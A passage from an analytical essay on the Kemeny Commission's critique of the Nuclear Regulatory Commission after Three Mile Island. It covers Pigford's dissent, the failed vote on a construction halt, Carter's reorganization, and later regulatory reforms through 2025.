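In other cases the NRC let plants run before it had settled safety questions about them. If a safety problem affected many plants, the agency could label it "generic", and an applicant then did not have to solve it to get a license. The commission did not object to this in principle, but the NRC had no strict procedure for resolving such problems on time, and the label could become a convenient way to put off a hard decision. One generic question, what would happen if the control rods failed to drop when needed, came up in 1969, and the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1984. The second reactor at Three Mile Island received its operating license with safety issues unresolved. When the accident happened thirteen months later, two NRC offices still shared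 responsibility for the reactor.

The commission also worried that two-step licensing might make the NRC reluctant to insist on changes. A utility needed a permit to build a plant and then a license to run it, and by the second step it had already spent the money on construction. Pigford answered that applicants described the main safety features well enough at the first step, and that the years of construction gave everyone time to learn from other plants. Neither side showed whether the money already spent had influenced a decision.

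Pigford's case was stronger on older plants. The commission found no systematic review of whether each older plant needed improvements to meet newer standards. Pigford pointed to a program that the NRC had started more than three years earlier. Under it, the NRC had sorted the operating plants, identified issues and in some cases required physical changes. He conceded that progress had been slow in some areas, including emergency plans.

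The NRC's inspectors relied heavily on the utilities' own records and did little independent testing. The commission wanted them to do more, but Pigford called this impractical because of the resources it would take. Some plants already had full-time NRC inspectors, and unannounced inspections were common at some. Creswell's trouble getting his superiors to listen suggests that Pigford was right to doubt whether more testing would solve the problem. The agency also collected huge numbers of reports from operating plants but had no systematic way of searching them for signs of danger. Government auditors had criticized this in 1978, and Pigford listed it among the NRC's main problems.

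The General Accounting Office's 1980 comparison of the investigations reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing a mindset directly, because it describes a judgment about safety rather than a lack of information.

### Promotion and the weighing of costs

The commission traced part of the NRC's mindset to the AEC, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the AEC in 1974 to separate the two jobs, and the NRC took over regulation. The commission believed that some of the old promotional philosophy had survived, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

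Pigford rejected the opposition between safety and convenience. He argued that every safety measure takes money and expert time and causes delay, that absolute safety is unattainable, and that overreaction harms society, as inaction does. In his view, an agency does not promote the industry merely by weighing these drawbacks. His logic is correct, and the commission itself accepted that some compromises were inevitable. But his defense holds only if the NRC was actually weighing the drawbacks of safety measures against their benefits. Pigford himself listed among the agency's failings that it had no quantified safety goals, could not set priorities in proportion to risk, and imposed many requirements without analyzing their value. It therefore had no consistent way to strike the balance he described, and his evidence suggests that it was too strict in some places and too lax in others.

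One disputed case concerned a guide the NRC proposed in 1978, which called for instruments with a wider range. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected. Pigford thought the proposal lacked a technical basis and had little to do with the accident. He said the instruments at Three Mile Island had enough range for the operators to diagnose the problem, but the control room displayed only part of that range. A wider range might have helped people assess the damage afterward.

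The commission's best evidence that regulators habitually promoted nuclear power comes from emergency planning. The NRC licensed plants without requiring their states to have evacuation plans. The commission found that both the AEC and the NRC had given planning a low priority, partly because officials trusted the plants' safeguards and partly because they wanted to avoid raising public concern. Planning an evacuation costs little compared with rebuilding a reactor, and an agency that holds back on planning to avoid worrying people is protecting the technology's reputation.

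### The agency in the emergency

Met Ed's emergency planning had to cover the area within two miles of the plant. During the accident, NRC officials discussed evacuating people up to 10 and then 20 miles away, and the surrounding counties had to write plans over a weekend.

The evacuation advice of Friday 30 March resulted from a coincidence. Staff at NRC headquarters had just estimated that a release from the plant could produce 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level when they heard that someone had measured 1,200 millirems an hour. A helicopter crew had taken this reading directly above a vent, where the radiation was far stronger than it would be on the ground. The staff took it as confirmation and recommended evacuation without checking. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, said that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

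The hydrogen scare lasted longer. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and the reactor's circuit normally contains almost none. Radiation does split water into hydrogen and oxygen, however, and over the weekend Mattson, who would later give the commission a clear account of his agency's mindset, feared with others that enough oxygen was collecting in the bubble to make it explosive. But when the water already contains plenty of dissolved hydrogen, any oxygen that forms quickly recombines with it. Victor Stello, who would present the inspectors' report on the operators that August, correctly argued this at the time.

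Officials overstated the danger both times, so simple complacency does not explain either mistake. The mistakes are linked to the mindset indirectly, because people who did not expect a serious accident had not prepared to manage one or decided in advance who would check a reading or settle a question of chemistry.

### The verdict on the NRC and Pigford's dissent

The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, was "unable to fulfill its responsibility for providing an acceptable level of safety". It found poor management as well as poor judgment. The agency's five commissioners were remote from much of its work, and the main offices worked largely on their own.

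The word "acceptable" is awkward here because the commission had declined to say how safe is safe enough. Pigford complained that his colleagues kept judging a risk they had not assessed. The verdict is easier to defend as a claim about the NRC's competence, because an agency that cannot pick out warnings from its own files cannot tell whether its plants meet any safety standard.

A second inquiry reached much the same verdict. Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer whom the NRC had hired to investigate the accident, reported in January 1980 that the agency was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". He judged it incapable, as it was then set up, of running an adequate national safety program, and thought the main deficiencies in reactor safety were problems of management rather than hardware. His verdict is more credible because his team worked separately from the commission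 and was criticizing its own client. But the two inquiries are not fully independent evidence, since they studied the same accident and many of the same witnesses and files. Rogovin's findings mainly show that the case against the NRC can rest on its management alone, regardless of what its staff believed.

Pigford's most basic objection was to the commission's discussion of attitudes. He wrote that nobody had directly examined the attitudes that existed before the accident, and that nobody could. Investigators can see which problems an agency took up, which rules it issued and what happened afterward. In his view, attitudes are better treated as symptoms of forces in the system, and no rule or reorganization is sure to change them. He would have centered the overall conclusion on the lack of an effective way to learn from experience at the plants, bring in up-to-date technology and train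 enough competent people.

Much of this is right. The commission had Mattson's testimony, but he was describing his colleagues' beliefs after the accident had discredited those beliefs, and the commission inferred the rest from the agency's conduct. The inference is strongest for the belief that equipment was what mattered, because it explains several separate practices: the lack of a human factors office, the single-failure rule and the choice of accidents to study. It is weaker for the belief that a good record proved safety, since an overworked agency might neglect small breaks without holding that belief. Pigford's version is also more practical, because someone can check whether an agency has a system for learning from experience.

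In his supplemental view, Russell Peterson wrote that neither the commission nor its staff was free of the mindset it had criticized, and he regretted that no technically qualified critic of nuclear safety had examined its work closely. His point about outside critics was fair. But he offered no more direct evidence of his colleagues' beliefs than the commission had of the NRC's, and a member who had simply weighed the same facts differently would have had trouble refuting the charge.

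Pigford also denied that the commission could judge the whole industry from one plant. As far as he knew, the investigators had questioned no one from companies unconnected with Three Mile Island, apart from one company they asked about an incident at Beznau, a Swiss plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1974. But the NRC's rules applied to every American plant, which supports extending the findings on regulation to the whole country. The crew at Davis-Besse, who worked for a different utility, had made the same mistake, which supports extending the findings on training to other plants with Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Neither fact shows much about how well other utilities managed their plants, as the commission conceded when it qualified its conclusion about the industry.

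Pigford's complaints about the staff report on the NRC were narrower. The staff had accepted one NRC employee's doubts about how well anyone understood the larger reactors, without asking the companies that built them. Pigford obtained statements from two of those companies and from Saul Levine, the NRC's head of research, who knew of no way that size had made the plants less safe. To make reactors larger, the designers had mostly added fuel assemblies and cooling loops of the kind they already used. Pigford also objected that the staff relied on a book by E. Rolph, who had not testified. These are fair criticisms of the staff's methods, but the findings on the relief valve and the missed warnings do not depend on either source.

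In *TMI Lessons*, a more recent blog essay critical of the NRC, Devanney makes an argument close to Pigford's about what shapes attitudes. He reads both the Kemeny and Rogovin reports as declaring the agency a failure, and objects that reorganizing it would not change its bureaucratic incentives. The commission had put attitudes "above all", but it could only recommend changes to organizations, procedures and training, and hope that attitudes would change as a result.

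## The recommendations, the vote on a construction halt and the response

The commission made 44 recommendations, each supported by a majority of its twelve members. Eleven concerned the NRC, and the most drastic was for Congress and the President to abolish the five-member body that ran it.

### A single head and an outside committee

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC with a new executive branch agency, headed by a single administrator from outside the NRC. The President would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent, to a long term that did not end with the President's own, but could remove the administrator at any time. The administrator would have wide freedom to reorganize the staff and would work in the same place as them, unlike the NRC's leaders, who worked in Washington while most of their staff were in the Maryland suburbs.

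Harry McPherson was the last member to accept this idea. He explained why at a joint hearing of House and Senate subcommittees on 31 October, transcribed in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). He read out sworn testimony from the NRC's commissioners. Hendrie, the chairman, had called himself "nominally the chief executive officer", and Gilinsky had said the commissioners were largely insulated from licensing. McPherson concluded that nobody was managing the agency. Kemeny added that a panel might suit an agency that set rates, which is mostly a matter of judgment, but that the NRC had a large staff to supervise.

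Several legislators were doubtful. Representative Jonathan Bingham thought that the mindset lay mainly in staff left over from the AEC, and that a range of views at the top was a safeguard. Senator Jennings Randolph feared that a White House keen on nuclear power would pressure a lone administrator. Kemeny replied that the Senate could refuse a bad nominee, and that voters should settle nuclear policy through national elections. Elections are a good way to decide whether the country should build reactors, but the safety of a particular valve does not depend on who wins them.

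As a safeguard, the commission proposed an oversight committee of up to 15 people, including at least one governor and members of the public. It would have its own staff and report at least once a year to the President and Congress on the agency and the industry. Taylor said he would have serious doubts about giving one person all the regulatory authority without the committee. Kemeny told the hearing that he did not think the commission would have voted for either proposal without the other.

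### Deadlines, training and emergency plans

Many of the other proposals addressed the lack of closure on safety issues. The Kemeny Commission wanted the agency to set deadlines for resolving generic safety issues and any questions it left open when it licensed a plant. Utilities and suppliers would also set deadlines, with penalties for missing them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of part-time outside experts, would gain the right to raise any safety issue in a licensing case and receive a formal reply. When the agency weighed safety against cost, it would have to explain its decision and favor the safety measure unless the cost clearly outweighed it.

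Operators would first graduate from a school that the agency had accredited, then learn to run their own plant. They would have to pass every part of the licensing examination and practice regularly on a simulator. The commission also wanted utilities to pay enough to attract good candidates. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had heard that a control room operator earned about $20,000 a year, and compared this unfavorably with airline pilots' pay.

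The commission proposed grouping the key measurements and warnings on one control room panel, with a copy in the shift supervisor's office. Haggerty thought the accident would have been impossible if such a panel had clearly shown the coolant's pressure and temperature. He was probably too confident, since the crew had explained away other evidence.

The commission thought that meeting regulations would never guarantee safety, so it asked the industry to set and enforce its own higher standards. It suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities had just created, for this role. It also recommended that each company have a separate safety group that reported to senior managers.

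The commission recommended that no new plant get an operating license until the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had approved its state's emergency plan. Under the existing rules, planning covered the area where a person might receive 25,000 millirems or more in a hypothetical severe accident. That dose was over 350 times the highest that the commission estimated anyone off the site had received at Three Mile Island, so people well outside the zone could have been in danger. The commission wanted plans for several kinds of accident, each with its own responses at different distances. It also wanted regional stocks of potassium iodide, which keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, and wanted new plants to be built as far as feasible from large populations.

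### Six votes out of twelve

These changes would take time, and the members disagreed about whether the NRC should allow new construction in the meantime. The main proposal was to issue no construction permits until the investigations were complete and the President and Congress had had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the recommendations. Six members voted for it, four voted against and two abstained. It failed because the rules required seven votes, a majority of the whole commission, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no.

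Another proposal would have stopped permits until the NRC adopted guidelines for remote sites. It also won six votes, with three against and Kemeny, Marrett and Trunk abstaining. The commission also considered a flat two-year halt.

Kemeny said that eight members had voted for at least one version, and their statements show who they were. Babbitt, Lewis, Marks, McPherson, Peterson and Taylor signed a supplemental view supporting the siting proposal. The other two were Kemeny, who had voted for the main proposal, and Trunk, who favored a halt with a fixed end. McPherson had rejected the main proposal because he could not tell when an "adequate opportunity" would be over, and Trunk would not support a halt of undefined length. The six votes for it must therefore have come from Kemeny and the other five signers. Each proposal fell one vote short, so McPherson could have carried the main one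 and Kemeny the one on siting. Kemeny did not support the siting proposal because the existing NRC could have ended that halt itself by adopting a new siting policy.

Pigford, by contrast, wrote that the commission had "repudiated the issue by a vote of 8 to 4". He cannot have meant that eight members opposed every halt, since eight had voted for one. He probably meant the vote on a stronger version of the main proposal, which Kemeny said he and three others had supported. If so, both men's counts of eight were correct but referred to different groups of members.

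The result leaked within hours. *Commission Hearing* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's transcript of the next day's meeting, begins with Kemeny's anger at a call from Diane Sawyer of CBS. Sawyer knew that he had abstained on the siting proposal and asked why he had blocked a halt. Lewis told him that his had been the crucial vote. At the joint hearing, Lewis complained that the commission had adopted its voting rules late. Kemeny answered that he had first proposed rules in August, with a threshold of eight votes, and that the members had adopted the final ones unanimously.

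Trunk objected that nobody had shown how an open-ended halt would make Three Mile Island safer or raise industry standards. She suggested two years for carrying out the recommendations and a separate probation of about five years for the plant's operator. She also disagreed with the commission about the press. It had found that the sources quoted in news coverage made more reassuring than alarming statements. Trunk, who had lived through the accident in Middletown, said the networks' evening news had terrified people by dwelling on what might happen. Both could be right, because one frightening report can alarm people more than several calm ones reassure them.

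Peterson saw the votes as a symptom of the mindset the commission had criticized, and he accused the commission of sharing it. He wrote that a minority had strongly resisted anything that might delay construction. The members' explanations give his accusation little support. Haggerty opposed every version because the commission had examined only one plant and a few companies, which he thought was no basis for penalizing a whole industry. Marrett abstained because she did not know what would have to happen before a halt could end. Peterson was also convinced that a much worse accident would happen somewhere, and he urged the government to develop an energy strategy that did not need nuclear fission. A much worse accident did happen seven years later, at Chernobyl, though in a reactor of a very different design.

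All twelve members did accept Haggerty's proposal for case-by-case decisions. Before issuing any license or permit, the NRC would have to consider the new safety improvements, review the company's competence and training, and approve the state and local emergency plans. Taylor called this a moratorium in itself. McPherson replied that some of the absent members had not thought they were voting for one. The proposal went further than the failed ones in one respect, because it covered operating licenses and so affected plants that were nearly ready to run. But it relied on the judgment of the NRC, which the commission had just found unable to ensure acceptable safety.

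### Congress and the industry react

Representative Edward Markey, who had written a bill for a six-month halt, told the commission that its report had ended "with a whimper and not a bang". He compared its approach to repairing a defective car while it was still moving. Ralph Nader also criticized the commission, which he thought was too quick to blame human error. Representative Richard Cheney said that supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already using the report to confirm their existing views.

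Bingham noted that some of the industry's supporters were presenting the failed vote on a construction halt as a victory. He thought this was misleading because so many members had wanted a halt. Representative Steven Symms said the industry accepted the recommendations addressed to it. INPO and a new center for analyzing safety problems would together employ more than 250 people.

The House Interior Committee had approved Markey's proposal by 23 votes to 7, but the full House defeated it by 254 to 135. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) treated the vote as a key test of opinion on nuclear power, but acknowledged that it was partly symbolic because the NRC had already voluntarily stopped issuing construction permits.

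### Carter keeps the five commissioners

On 7 December, in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, President Carter (1979) said that he fully agreed with the letter, spirit and intent of the recommendations. But his plan for the NRC departed from the most important one by keeping the five commissioners. It would strengthen their chairman, who would run the agency day to day, choose key staff and act for the other commissioners in an emergency. Carter promised to appoint a chairman from outside and asked Ahearne to serve until then.

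Carter adopted other proposals more directly. He gave FEMA the lead in emergency planning outside the plants and told it to review the plans of every state with an operating reactor by June 1980. He promised an independent advisory committee and sped up a program to put a federal inspector at every site. He endorsed the NRC's pause in licensing but wanted it to end within six months. With a crisis in Iran threatening oil supplies, he argued against a long moratorium, saying that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day.

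Hendrie, no longer chairman but still one of the five commissioners, agreed with almost all the recommendations in a letter to Representative Toby Moffett two weeks later (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). He thought the agency could carry out most of them without new laws and expected the industry to gain from them in the long run. He objected to letting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards take part in licensing hearings, which he thought would compromise the committee's independence. The NRC had also not decided whether to accredit operators' schools. His letter suggests that the NRC accepted new duties more readily than changes in who held power over it.

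### What the government and the industry carried out

Carter's reorganization took effect in October 1980. The chairman became the NRC's principal executive officer and gained sole authority in an emergency, while the five commissioners together kept control of policy, rules and final decisions in licensing cases. This dealt with much of what McPherson had complained about. But Carter never installed his outsider as chairman, and Ahearne still held the post when Carter left office. Ronald Reagan made Hendrie chairman again for a few months in 1981.

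Carter created an oversight committee in March 1980 with Babbitt as chairman, but it lapsed in 1981. This left a stronger NRC chairman without the permanent outside scrutiny that Taylor had considered essential to concentrating power. Keeping the other four commissioners reduced the danger, but they were no substitute for a body that would also watch the industry.

The NRC improved how it learned from experience. In 1979, before the commission reported, it set up an office to analyze events at operating plants and chose Carlyle Michelson, whose warning about small breaks had gone unheeded, as its first director. It also required plants to install displays that showed the most important safety readings together, much as Haggerty had wanted. Deadlines worked less well, and the NRC did not issue the long-delayed rule on control rods until 1984.

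Operators got the better training that the commission had asked for, but the industry accredited utilities' programs itself, through an academy it set up under INPO. In 1985 the NRC endorsed this arrangement instead of writing binding rules. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required such rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993.

INPO also sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It gives its ratings to the plant's owners and insurers but does not publish them. Managers may speak more frankly to colleagues who keep their answers private, and a bad rating can raise a company's insurance costs. But the public cannot check whether INPO is strict. The commission had wanted industry standards in addition to open oversight, but only the industry's part became permanent.

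In August 1980 the NRC adopted emergency planning rules with a zone of about 10 miles for protection against direct exposure and one of about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Both were far larger than the old two-mile zone at Three Mile Island, though the commission had advised against relying on one set of distances. FEMA assesses the plans outside the plant, but the NRC makes the final decision. The rules contributed to the closure of the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island. The county and state refused to take part in evacuation planning, and in 1989 the plant's owner agreed to close it without ever running it commercially. The NRC did less about potassium iodide. Hendrie had written that the agency was considering mandatory supplies, but in 2001 it required states only to consider stocking the pills for the public.

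In August 1980, two months after Carter's deadline, the NRC issued its first full-power license since the accident. The Kemeny Commission could not agree on a construction halt, but a long one followed anyway, mostly for economic reasons. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and the NRC did not authorize work on a new power plant until 2012. That approval combined permission to build with permission to operate, as the Kemeny Commission had suggested for plants with sufficiently complete designs.

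### Signs of effect

The NRC published a ten-year review of the recommendations in 1989, but a list of actions taken cannot show whether accidents became less likely. No American power reactor has melted down in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1979, which suggests that the risk fell but doesn't rule out luck. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, and one meltdown was bound to happen somewhere in the whole record of about 4,480 reactor-years, the chance of it happening in the first 480 would be 480/4,480, or about one in nine.

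Unplanned shutdowns are a better guide to safety than accidents because they happen more often. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year, and by the 2000s this happened less than once a year. Each shutdown relies on the safety systems, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer chances for something else to go wrong. It is hard to say how much the commission contributed to this improvement, because the NRC and the industry had started many of their reforms before it reported, and utilities also lose money whenever a plant stops.

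A later incident at Davis-Besse, the plant where operators had made the crucial mistake in 1977, showed how incomplete the change was. In March 2002, workers there found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had suspected cracking at such plants and had considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so in large part to spare the owner expense. The commission had made a very similar complaint 23 years earlier, that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

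### Presidential control since 2025

In 2025, the law still provided for five commissioners and allowed a President to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That June, President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said he had been given no cause. In February, Trump had ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review.

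Kemeny and his colleagues had also wanted a President to be able to remove the head of nuclear regulation at will, so they might not have objected to the dismissal in principle. But their plan paired that power with an oversight committee and a stronger panel of outside experts. A May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum.
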